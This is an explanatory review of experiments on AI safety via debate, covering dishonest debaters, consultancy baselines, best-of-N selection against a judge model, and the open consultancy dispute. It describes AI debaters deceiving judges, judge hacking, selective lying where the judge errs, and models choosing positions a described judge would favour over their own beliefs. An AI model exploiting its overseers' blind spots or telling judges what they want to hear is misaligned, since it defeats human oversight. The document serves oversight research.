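# Debate experiments with optimized and deliberately dishonest debaters after 2022

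## What debate claims and what the early experiments left untested

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a contribution to what researchers now call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors.

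Developers usually train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward outputs that rate well. This works as long as the raters can tell a true answer from a plausible one; otherwise, the model learns to sound right. Debate also relies on a human judge, but it helps the judge by adding an opponent that is as capable as the model being supervised and has a strong incentive to expose its mistakes.

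### The game and its central assumption

In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, though they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the transcript and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by going easy on the other.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to rule on the last disputed point, without surveying everything relevant to the choice. All the possible arguments form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one path down it. If both debaters pick their best moves, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as a novice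 can learn which of two Go masters is stronger from the final score of a game.

A formal version of debate replaces the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that it stays practical as problems grow. Alone, H can answer the questions in the complexity class P. If one adviser supplies evidence x and H checks it, the pair can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) accepts?", which make up the class NP. If an opponent then replies with y, the form becomes "is there an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts?" With polynomially many turns, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.

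For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are up to 2ⁿ. She splits the range in half and gives a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the counts is also false, and Bob picks a half whose count is false. Alice splits that half the same way, Bob picks again, and after about n rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality.

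The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. For real judges and models, the proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hope that if this is true, both debaters at equilibrium (where neither can gain by changing strategy alone) will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

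### Training with debate and answering with debate

Debate was proposed as a way to train models. A developer would have a model debate copies of itself (self-play) and update it toward whatever won. Because human verdicts are expensive, a second model trained to predict them could judge most of the games. After training, users would not need to hold a debate. They could ask a question and take the answer the model would have opened with. Bowman's 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describe the same plan for language models, using reinforcement learning to reward each debater according to the judge's confidence in its answer.

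Many experiments instead have a finished model debate and measure judge accuracy, meaning how often the verdict matches the known correct answer. This treats debate as a way of answering questions and sets a different standard for success.

Suppose an honest debater beats the best available liar on some question with probability p. If both debaters tell the truth, each wins half the time by symmetry. A debater that switches to the lie wins with probability 1 − p, so honesty is the better strategy whenever p is above one half. In that respect, training debaters requires a less accurate judge than relying on the judge for answers does, since a judge who is right 55% of the time would favor honesty but be nearly useless as a source of answers.

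In another respect it is stricter, because the inequality has to hold for every question. A debater that learns where the judge goes wrong can lie there and tell the truth everywhere else, so a high average doesn't rule out selective lying. Accuracy measured with untrained debaters also describes only the starting point. Self-play then moves them toward whatever wins, which may include judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

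### Consultancy, the comparison condition

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, the standard way to measure what the opponent contributes to debate by removing the opponent. A single adviser argues for one of two answers, and a coin flip decides whether that answer is true or false. They meant it as a worst-case version of RLHF, with one unreliable expert advising one non-expert.

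The score takes some care to read. Let t be the probability that the judge accepts the adviser's answer when it is true, and f the probability that the judge accepts it when it is false. Then

judge accuracy = ½·t + ½·(1 − f) = ½ + ½·(t − f).

A judge who always believes the adviser (t = f = 1) scores 50%, and so does a judge who never believes the adviser. The score depends only on the difference between t and f, so it measures how well the judge tells an honest adviser from a dishonest one.

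The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* criticises the language-model judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) for believing its consultant about 90% of the time. That study found that judge accuracy rose as researchers selected debaters for persuasiveness. When a consultant is assigned true and false answers equally often, a judge this trusting must accept at least 80% of the false ones, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60%. Some of debate's lead over such a baseline may come from a second debater making the judge less likely to agree by default.

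Consultancy is also harder on the judge than ordinary use of an assistant. Michael and colleagues point out that a model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time, and that a trusting judge would do better with it than with a consultant. So a protocol can beat consultancy without beating asking a good model and believing its answer.

### Experiments up to the end of 2022

Irving and colleagues ran one quantitative experiment, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw a digit hidden from the judge. Each claimed a label, and they took turns revealing pixels, six or four in all. The judge was a small neural network that identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

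The liar in this experiment was strongly optimized. The experimenters assigned it the false side, but it could try all nine wrong labels and counted as the winner if any of them worked. Both players chose their pixels with a tree search that simulated 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge, so every move was selected for its effect on that particular judge. The liar's wins clustered on a few confusions, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues blamed a rule that let players reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player couldn't show the blank spot where an 8 would need ink. The search exploited a weakness in the rules, and an average of 88.9% can hide that kind of failure. Still, a player who can reveal only true pixels has very little room to deceive. The same paper describes an informal game in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph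 showed a cat or a dog. It describes lying as extremely difficult but reports no formal results.

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to text. Each of several agents was assigned one answer to a reading-exam question, right or wrong. It then picked the sentences from the passage that most raised a judge model's confidence in that answer. Some agents searched exhaustively, and others learned to predict which sentences would sway the judge. People then answered the question after seeing one chosen sentence without the rest of the passage. With the best agent on RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese students, people chose the agent's answer 74.6% of the time when it was right and 31.1% of the time when it was wrong.

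That advantage for truth is smaller than it looks, because people who saw no sentence already picked the right answers 52.5% of the time and a given wrong answer 15.8% of the time. Seeing a sentence chosen to support a right answer made people pick it about 22 points more often. For a wrong answer the increase was about 15 points, which nearly doubled how often people picked it. On RACE, agents that searched directly against the judge model persuaded people slightly less often than agents that had learned to predict it, an early hint of judge hacking. Perez and colleagues suspected that the search sometimes found sentences that swayed the judge model for no reason a person would recognise. Like the pixel players, these agents could quote but could not make claims of their own.

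Free-form argument needed harder questions, and most debate experiments between 2022 and 2024 took them from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). This dataset contains multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). People who had read the whole passage wrote the questions, and readers under tight time limits could answer only half of them. People with enough time answered 93.5% correctly, and the best models of the day 55.4%. The dataset suits debate because an experimenter can show the passage to the debaters and withhold it from the judge. This creates an information gap, in which the judge's disadvantage comes only from not having seen the text.

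In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers, assigned them right and wrong answers to defend in about equal numbers, and paid a bonus whenever a judge picked the writer's side. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. Quotations from the text made them more accurate, but adding the written arguments did not.

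One obvious explanation was that neither argument included a rebuttal of the other. So Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, had ten writers add rebuttals and offered a larger bonus for winning with the wrong answer. They also used a pool of better judges, who had five minutes with the story. Judges who saw the rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time, against 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and quotations, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both studies used a human adversary with money at stake and no AI debater. Beyond ordinary hiring and bonuses, nobody had trained or selected the writers' arguments against these judges.

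Two other papers from 2022 tested AI help without staging a debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries. The researchers had asked people to write some of the summaries with a flaw that would be hard to detect. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The deceivers were human, and the critic had only learned to imitate critiques that people had written.

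Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people chat with an error-prone assistant while answering exam questions from the MMLU benchmark or QuALITY questions under a five-minute limit. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 75.4% on MMLU and from 48.6% to 76.8% on QuALITY, well above the assistant's accuracy alone. Participants sometimes accepted the assistant's confident mistakes, but nobody had asked or trained it to mislead, and no opponent took part.

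By the end of 2022, debaters had been strongly optimized only in experiments where they could not use language, and no experiment with free-form language had optimized a debater to deceive.

### The objection

No single author seems to have stated the resulting objection in full, so this is a reconstruction. Debate is supposed to make truth win against a skilled liar who has searched for whatever fools the judge. If the liars in an experiment are clumsy or barely trying, a good score mostly reflects their weakness. The null results of Parrish and colleagues are likewise weak evidence against debate, because nobody had optimized the honest side either.

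Concerns about optimized debaters come largely from people who favour this kind of research. In 2018, Irving and colleagues titled one subsection "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!", and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* raised the question of whether people could still judge accurately when debaters had "superior persuasion and deception ability". Saunders and colleagues listed under-optimized models among their limitations. They had found that larger models critiqued their own answers better, but did not know whether this encouraging trend would survive reinforcement learning on both the answering model and the critic. Bowman and colleagues wrote that prompting a model to debate only approximates the protocol, which needs "a training objective that sets up adversarial incentives".

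Michael and colleagues came closest to stating the full objection. They wrote that their debaters might have missed strong dishonest strategies, in which case the judges' high accuracy was partly due to the dishonest debaters' mistakes. Finding out would take "more optimization pressure on debaters". Arnesen, Rein and Michael later gave the same reason for training models to debate. They wanted to see whether the protocol "can withstand optimization pressure".

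None of this shows that debate fails. Optimization acts on the honest debater too, and if refuting a lie is easier than telling one, more training should help the judge. The criticism is that nobody had tested whether it does.

"Looking" can be divided into six conditions, which experiments since 2023 have met in different combinations. None of these papers uses this exact division.

1. Someone defends a falsehood. All the early experiments had this except the one by Bowman and colleagues.

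2. That debater is optimized against the judge. An instruction to deceive is a poor substitute, and so is a cash bonus. Before 2023 only the pixel players and the sentence-picking agents clearly qualified.

3. The opponent is optimized too. Irving and colleagues assume debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other cannot refute. Training the liar alone tests how gullible the judge is, which is a different question from whether debate works.

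4. The debaters exceed the judge in ability, and not only in information. The 2018 experiment knowingly replaced "thinks better" with "knows more", and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) still created its gap by hiding the story. A verified quotation can close an information gap on the spot. It does little for a judge with an ability gap, who reasons less well or lacks the background to follow the point, and who is more exposed to obfuscated arguments, whose flaws nobody can pin down.

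5. The debaters choose their side. In the original game "no one is forced to lie". Experimenters usually assign sides instead, on the reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. That is a fair inference if honesty does beat every liar. When it wins only 85% of the time, one needs to see what a debater does with the other 15%, and a debater under orders can't show that.

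6. The dishonesty is the model's own. A model that argues for a falsehood because its prompt says so is following instructions, perhaps badly: Michael and colleagues suspected that training for helpfulness and honesty had made their AI consultants poor liars. Freedom to choose a side doesn't settle this, because a debater may pick a wrong answer simply by believing it. The condition requires a model that represents the answer as false and argues for it anyway, without anyone having told it to.

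## Ordering debaters to defend wrong answers

The simplest way to create a dishonest debater is to assign it the wrong answer and tell it to win. Every trial set up this way includes a debater defending a falsehood, and the experimenter knows which one it is.

Assigning a debater a wrong answer simulates the case a capable adversary might make for it, but not the decisions that come before the argument. A model that deceived people on its own initiative would decide when to lie. It could also choose which falsehood to tell, whereas experimenters usually take one from a multiple-choice list.

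### Skilled humans and a judge who hasn't read the story

In 2023, Michael and colleagues used human debaters because people were the strongest debaters they could find. They recruited 19 participants at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The questions came from the harder part of QuALITY and were about science-fiction stories. Each debate set the correct answer against the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often marked as the best distractor.

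Both debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only the parts they chose to quote. They wrote opening statements simultaneously and then took turns, with up to 750 characters a turn. Up to 250 of those characters could be verified quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they came from the story. Between rounds the judge asked questions, gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to go on. The judge's score rose with the probability given to the correct answer and fell slightly with every extra round. Each debater's score depended on the probability the judge gave their side. Consultants worked under the same rules with twice the space per turn.

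Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions, some with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. People judged all of them.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Newly quoted characters per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

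With human debaters, adding an opponent raised judges' accuracy by ten percentage points (p = 0.04), and the transcripts were about a third shorter. Because some questions were ambiguous, the researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%. The ten-point difference is barely significant after correcting for which judges took part (p = 0.049). The comparison is also harder to interpret because debates began in February 2023 and consultancies, the baseline, only in June, by which time participants had practised debate for months.

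On one question, the honest debater's rebuttal changed the judge's mind. The judge had to say why Pashkov, a Russian agent in a Cold War spy story, sells small arms to some Cubans. The dishonest debater said that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, and supported this with a genuine quotation in which he tells them he favors disturbances near the United States. The judge then gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. The honest debater pointed to later passages in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car and the Cubans complain of being framed. By the end, the judge gave 99% to the correct answer, that Pashkov was using the Cubans as scapegoats. In a consultancy on the same question, with no opponent, a consultant argued for the wrong answer using much the same early scenes, and the judge got it wrong.

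Michael and colleagues' explanation is that a consultant's unsupported claims have little credibility, so consultants rely on quotations. In a debate, a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. They also sorted the judges' mistakes by cause. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, a problem the researchers expect to grow as consultants become more skilled. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to use available evidence from the story, which more skill should fix. Each condition produced only about 25 mistakes, so each percentage represents around a dozen cases. The researchers acknowledge that more skill would also help the dishonest debater.

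The earlier studies by Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate on the same dataset. Michael and colleagues point out that judges in those studies could skim the story themselves and could not question the debaters. Those debates also had a fixed length, so a debater could make a last claim knowing that nobody would answer it.

### GPT-4 as a liar

With GPT-4, the advantage of debate disappeared. Splitting the consultancies by side shows why. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a badly executed lie gave judges a strong signal, whereas an honest consultant left them with doubts they could not resolve.

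To catch GPT-4 defending a wrong answer, participants advised each other to ask it for a summary of the whole story, because it might give away the correct answer while summarising. Asking about the other answer often worked too. GPT-4 was a weak debater whichever answer it defended. About 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters, and judges rated it much lower than humans for engaging with its opponent's arguments.

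When a liar gives itself away, its opponent has little to expose, so this null result is weak evidence against debate. Michael and colleagues read more into it by comparing GPT-4 with skilled students. Accuracy was higher with the students than with GPT-4 in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%), as one would hope if debate copes better with stronger liars. But neither GPT-4 figure differed significantly from either human figure, and students differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill.

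An obvious remedy would be to use a model that had not been trained to be honest. Khan, first author of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, wrote in an online discussion that his team had tried the base version of GPT-4, which had no such training, and found that it could barely follow the instructions. They would have liked a model trained only to be helpful, but no leading lab offered one, so the models they had that could follow the rules of a debate had also been trained not to lie.

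### Arguing against a measured belief

A debater assigned a wrong answer may not be lying, since the model may believe it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate lying from being wrong by measuring the models' beliefs first. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's belief changed, which left 145.

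Next, before each debate or consultancy, a model read a description of the judge and stated which position it preferred to defend. The researchers had written the description to clash with the model's belief. Models often chose the position the described judge would like over their own, but rarely did so without a description (p < 0.0001 for the difference). The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not play the described character and had instructions to be objective.

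To compare persuasiveness, Carro and colleagues used Elo ratings, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. The size of the effect varied by model and was large for Claude Sonnet 4. In debates where the second speaker could see the first speaker's argument, o3 had an overall rating of 107.6 and Claude had 6.0, which means o3 would be expected to win about 64% of the time. When each defended its own beliefs, their ratings were nearly equal.

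Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but that seems too strong. On a given question, the judge reached the same verdict in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers suspect that its prior opinions played a large part. Many of the questions were also lopsided, such as whether a court judge should take a bribe or a personal trainer should invent qualifications. If Haiku, the judge, shared the debaters' views on these, models defending their beliefs were also defending what it already thought. They would then win more often than when arguing against their beliefs, even if they were excellent liars, and the ratings can't show which explanation is right.

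However, Carro and colleagues also gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against, without saying which was which. GPT-5 preferred the arguments *against* the model's belief for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 on each). Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it seems to in people, though they doubt how far the comparison with people holds. Another possible explanation is that the unpopular side of a lopsided question needs more evidence. Either way, these models could still write a good case for something they reject, despite their honesty training. The experiment doesn't show whether they could deceive a judge about a fact, because the questions had no correct answers and so there was no judge accuracy to measure.

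### Letting the adviser choose its side

Switching sides is relevant to a proposal about consultancy in Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), in which the adviser would pick its own answer and argue for it. Training would reward the adviser according to how likely the judge thinks its answer is to be right. After training, users would accept the adviser's answer without a verdict from the judge.

Letting an untrustworthy adviser choose which side to argue can work in the judge's favor. Suppose that on some question the judge accepts the best case for the truth 60% of the time and the best case for the falsehood 50% of the time. If a coin flip assigns the side, the judge is right 55% of the time. An adviser that is free to choose, knows these odds and wants only to be believed will pick the truth every time, even though the judge is hardly better than chance.

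Letting an adviser choose which answer to defend also helps when finding the answer takes a long calculation. An adviser with an assigned side has no reason to start a calculation that might contradict it, while one that can choose may calculate first and then defend the result. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, trained with reinforcement learning, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

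Part of debate's lead over consultancy may come from experimenters making consultants defend answers they would not endorse. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this requirement can make consultancy look artificially weak. They let the consultant defend its own answer instead, and debate still led on three of their five pairings of models.

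In the human results, judges were right 74% of the time in consultancy overall and 60% of the time against dishonest consultants. If consultants argued each side equally often, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones, slightly better than the 84% they managed in debate. Debate's whole ten-point lead therefore comes from the dishonest half of the consultancies. On these figures, a consultant who told the truth about 86% of the time would have matched debate. A less honest one might have too, since judges who knew it was usually honest would have trusted it more.

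The argument for the coin flip is that oversight exists to catch dishonest advisers, and mixing in more honest advice raises the score without making the judge any better at spotting a lie. One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments made a related point in reply to Roger: if a model is known to be right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising it at all. The researcher added that debaters trained to win would also choose their answers, so open consultancy should be compared with an equally open form of debate. Roger accepted the coin flip as a baseline for testing whether debate works, rather than for finding the best way to use an untrusted expert.

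Khan disputed the premise that the truth is more convincing when an adviser speaks alone. A lone expert could give a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either. In a debate the judge sees both arguments and has to choose, and Khan argued that this comparison is most of what helps the judge. On questions where the false case is more convincing, an adviser that picks whichever side is more likely to be believed will lie every time, while one assigned a side by coin flip will still tell the truth half the time. The standard baseline, which uses the coin flip, is therefore a worst case in what the dishonest adviser says, but not in how often it lies. Roger conceded that open consultancy, where the adviser chooses its side, would probably do worse than debate with very capable AIs, but thought that only experiments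 could show on which tasks this begins to matter.

The dispute is partly over what the baseline is for. Someone choosing a system to use should want debate to beat an adviser that picks its own side, and so far the human experiment hasn't shown that. Assigning the adviser's side by coin flip is the better test of whether an opponent helps a judge see through a lie. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring the reward an agent earns for arguing the true answer minus what it earns for arguing the false one, which avoids guessing what the adviser would choose. If reward means winning the verdict, the human figures give a difference of about 48 points in consultancy and 68 in debate.

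### Which of the six conditions assignment meets

Assigning a debater the wrong answer guarantees, by itself, only the first condition, that someone defends a falsehood. The student debaters partly met the second and third, optimization of the liar and of its opponent. They practised for months, learned the correct answer after each session and met to discuss the sessions that had gone wrong. But nobody selected or trained their arguments against the judge, and GPT-4 had only a prompt with a few worked examples. The fourth condition, an ability gap, was missing because the judges' main disadvantage was that they hadn't read the story. Assignment rules out the fifth, a chosen side, by definition, and an order to deceive can't reveal the sixth, dishonesty that comes from the model itself. The models that Carro and colleagues studied did choose sides, sometimes against their own stated views,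 but they were instructed to win, and the questions had no false side.

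## Selecting the most persuasive arguments

A debater told to defend a falsehood may still do it badly. Researchers can make the same model lie more persuasively by asking it for many arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince the judge. This is the easiest way to meet the objection's second condition, optimization against the judge, because it needs no training.

### Two ways to strengthen a debater

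In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N versions of its next argument. A second model, the preference model, scores them, and only the top-scoring version goes into the transcript. With N = 16, the chosen argument has a 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, chance of coming from the best 5% of what the model writes.

Selection is limited because it doesn't change the model's weights. An argument that the model would write with probability p has N chances to appear, so best-of-N produces it with probability at most Np. If a debater would hit a judge's blind spot once in a million attempts, best-of-16 will exploit it at most sixteen times in a million.

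Critique-and-refinement adds a revision step. The debater drafts an argument, another model writes several critiques of it, the preference model picks the most helpful critique, and the debater rewrites the draft in response.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, used both methods to build debaters of different strengths. Best-of-N produced the more persuasive debaters, and combining it with the other method did no better for the same number of model calls. GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the main judge, and it couldn't see the story in either role. The experimenters therefore selected arguments for their appeal to that particular judge, which is the most direct way to optimize against a judge without training.

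### The tournament

The questions and the hidden story followed the design of Michael and colleagues, with the correct answer set against the most tempting wrong one. The debaters wrote simultaneously in each of three rounds and could plan in a private scratchpad. Quotations that didn't match the story stayed in the transcript, labeled "unverified", and the judge had instructions not to trust them.

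Language-model judges favor longer arguments, even poor ones. Khan and colleagues therefore capped debaters at 150 words per argument and consultants at 300, which limited both kinds of transcript to 900 words. The judge models also tended to favor an answer because of its position, so each one judged every debate twice, with the answers' order reversed the second time.

Both debaters received nearly identical prompts, which did not tell the debater with the wrong answer that its answer was wrong. Models still often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer. They conceded less often when given the most tempting wrong answer, because a long story usually contains some passages that seem to support it.

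Twenty debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision, played a tournament on 291 questions. In each match the two debaters argued both sides of every question, so neither could gain by drawing the easier answers. The results gave each debater an Elo rating E, fitted so that

probability that debater 1 beats debater 2 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A 100-point lead gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%.

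Researchers can calculate this rating without knowing which answers are correct, so they could use it on questions that nobody can answer. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. The gap between the two measures how much a debater gains from defending the correct answer. When two copies of a debater argue with each other, the formula converts a gap of 100 points to a judge accuracy of 64%, and a gap of 200 to 76%.

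The gap between a debater's ratings on the true and false sides does not have to grow as the debater becomes more persuasive. If the gap is 100 points and selection adds 100 points to both ratings, the debater will beat its former self 64% of the time, but the judge will be no more accurate than before. If selection instead adds 150 points on the true side and 50 on the false side, accuracy rises to 76%. If it adds 50 on the true side and 150 on the false side, accuracy falls to 50%. The tournament was designed to find out which of these happens.

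### How selection changed the verdicts

Debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when they defended the truth. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating. The same trend appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were the judges, even though the arguments had been selected to persuade GPT-4-Turbo.

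With the strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo using best-of-16, judge accuracy was as follows.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Selection had the opposite effect on consultants. Judge accuracy fell as they became more persuasive, because they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers but poor at arguing for incorrect ones, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for incorrect ones.

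Part of this contrast results from the scoring. This judge believed its consultants about 90% of the time, which capped its accuracy at 60%. If it had believed them 80% of the time, the cap would have been 70%, so more persuasive consultants were bound to hurt accuracy. Debate has no such cap, because one debater's win is the other's loss. The rise in accuracy with stronger debaters is therefore more informative, since accuracy could also have fallen.

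Selection contributed to the rise, but it is less clear how much. Within both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, choosing from more samples made debaters more persuasive and judges more accurate, though for GPT-4-Turbo the gains in persuasiveness levelled off at about N = 16. However, the best predictor of a debater's rating was its underlying language model, and a better model may read the story better and find better quotations. Such a difference in capability is weak evidence about the effects of adversarial pressure.

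Khan and colleagues also tried the base version of GPT-4 as the preference model, so that the arguments no longer matched the judge's preferences. Accuracy was lower and less closely linked to debater skill. Judge hacking would instead make accuracy lowest when the arguments best matched the judge's preferences. At this level of selection pressure, choosing arguments the judge preferred seems to have made it more accurate.

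### People as judges

In the main human test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read the transcripts (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions between rounds (p = 0.048). Asking questions made no difference to accuracy in debate. People also had a fair sense of when they might be wrong. In debates where they could not ask questions, dropping verdicts given with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

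Debate had shown no such advantage in the New York University experiment with GPT-4, perhaps because the model was bad at lying. The ten-point lead here fits that explanation, since a newer model with best-of-16 selection lied better. But the judges, prompts and rules also differed, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often leaving out a passage that settled the question. Selection can do little about this because the preference model had no access to the story. It could rank the quotations it was given but couldn't detect when all sixteen arguments had missed the decisive one. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

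To check whether stronger debaters also helped people, Khan and colleagues compared the GPT-4 debater from their main test, rated 141, with two weaker ones, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 rated −60. People were less accurate with both weaker debaters than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. However, the two weaker debaters produced very similar results despite being 139 points apart, which suggests that people and language models find different things persuasive. The evidence for human judges comes from only these three debaters, each built on a different language model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

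### What made lying harder

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that all their models had been through RLHF, so it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. They also acknowledge that the judge had less information than the debaters but not less ability, and that the results depend on verified quotations.

They tested that dependence by removing either the quotations or the arguments. Judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because a dishonest debater could then invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. Adding free-form argument to the quotations helped the dishonest side and lowered accuracy. This resembles the earlier finding by Parrish and colleagues that quotations helped people and written arguments did not. A debate about a scientific theory or strategic advice may have no source text for software to check quotations against.

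Khan and colleagues had also removed some of the judge's weaknesses before the tournament began. Word limits stopped debaters from winning by length, reversing the order cancelled the effect of position, and a rewritten prompt made the judge less likely to credit unverified quotations. These controls are sensible in a test of whether argument favors truth. But they close off the exploits that an optimizer would probably find first, and over a long training run it would keep searching for others after the experimenters had stopped patching.

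Valentine, one of the paper's authors, wrote in an online discussion that the team had first tried debates without a hidden text on several datasets. These debates did not improve on the judge's unaided answers, and after a few weeks the team moved to QuALITY. Valentine didn't think the failures were strong evidence against debate, but pointed out that the team had tested the link between rating and accuracy only on QuALITY.

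Valentine also considered human debaters who knew that their judge was a language model. They would probably try "a lot of weird adversarial strategies", and Valentine would not be surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. Valentine would not count this heavily against debate, since current language models are much more vulnerable to odd attacks than people are. But in the original proposal, a model judges most of the training games, so a weakness peculiar to model judges would matter a good deal during training, even if people made the final checks.

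### Whether sampling can stand in for training

Nobody had trained the debaters, and one reader of the paper thought the result would therefore generalize much less far. This reader had expected "more persuasive" to mean that the debaters had followed the judge's gradient, with their weights adjusted in whatever direction most increased the judge's approval. Khan replied that best-of-N is "a really good approximation" of fine-tuning a model with reinforcement learning (RL). Valentine called it a reasonable approximation of "moderate amounts of RL training" and added that real training could apply much more pressure. The reader still regarded the method as weak optimization.

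Khan's position has some mathematical support. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, showed that best-of-n yields essentially the same distribution of outputs as RLHF if the reward is rescaled without changing the order of the outputs. Let u be the fraction of a model's own arguments that score below a given argument. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that argument by n·u^(n−1). RLHF usually includes a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model, and its ideal solution multiplies the probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). If the reward is log u and β is 1/(n − 1), the two factors match. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) describes an RLHF algorithm that builds the effect of selection into the weights by training a model to imitate its own best-of-N choices.

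However, the match depends on using log u as the reward, which is a mild choice. Since u can't exceed 1, log u is nearly flat at the top, so an argument in the top 1% of the model's output gets almost the same reward as one in the top 0.01%. Training on log u therefore does little to favor the rare argument that fools the judge completely. An ordinary reward can favor it strongly. Best-of-16 also can make an argument at most sixteen times as likely as before, whereas training can gradually make a rare trick common and then build on it.

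Training also lets a debater reuse what worked on earlier questions. Best-of-N selects arguments separately for each question, so a debater that happens to find a phrase that always sways the judge is no more likely to use it on the next question.

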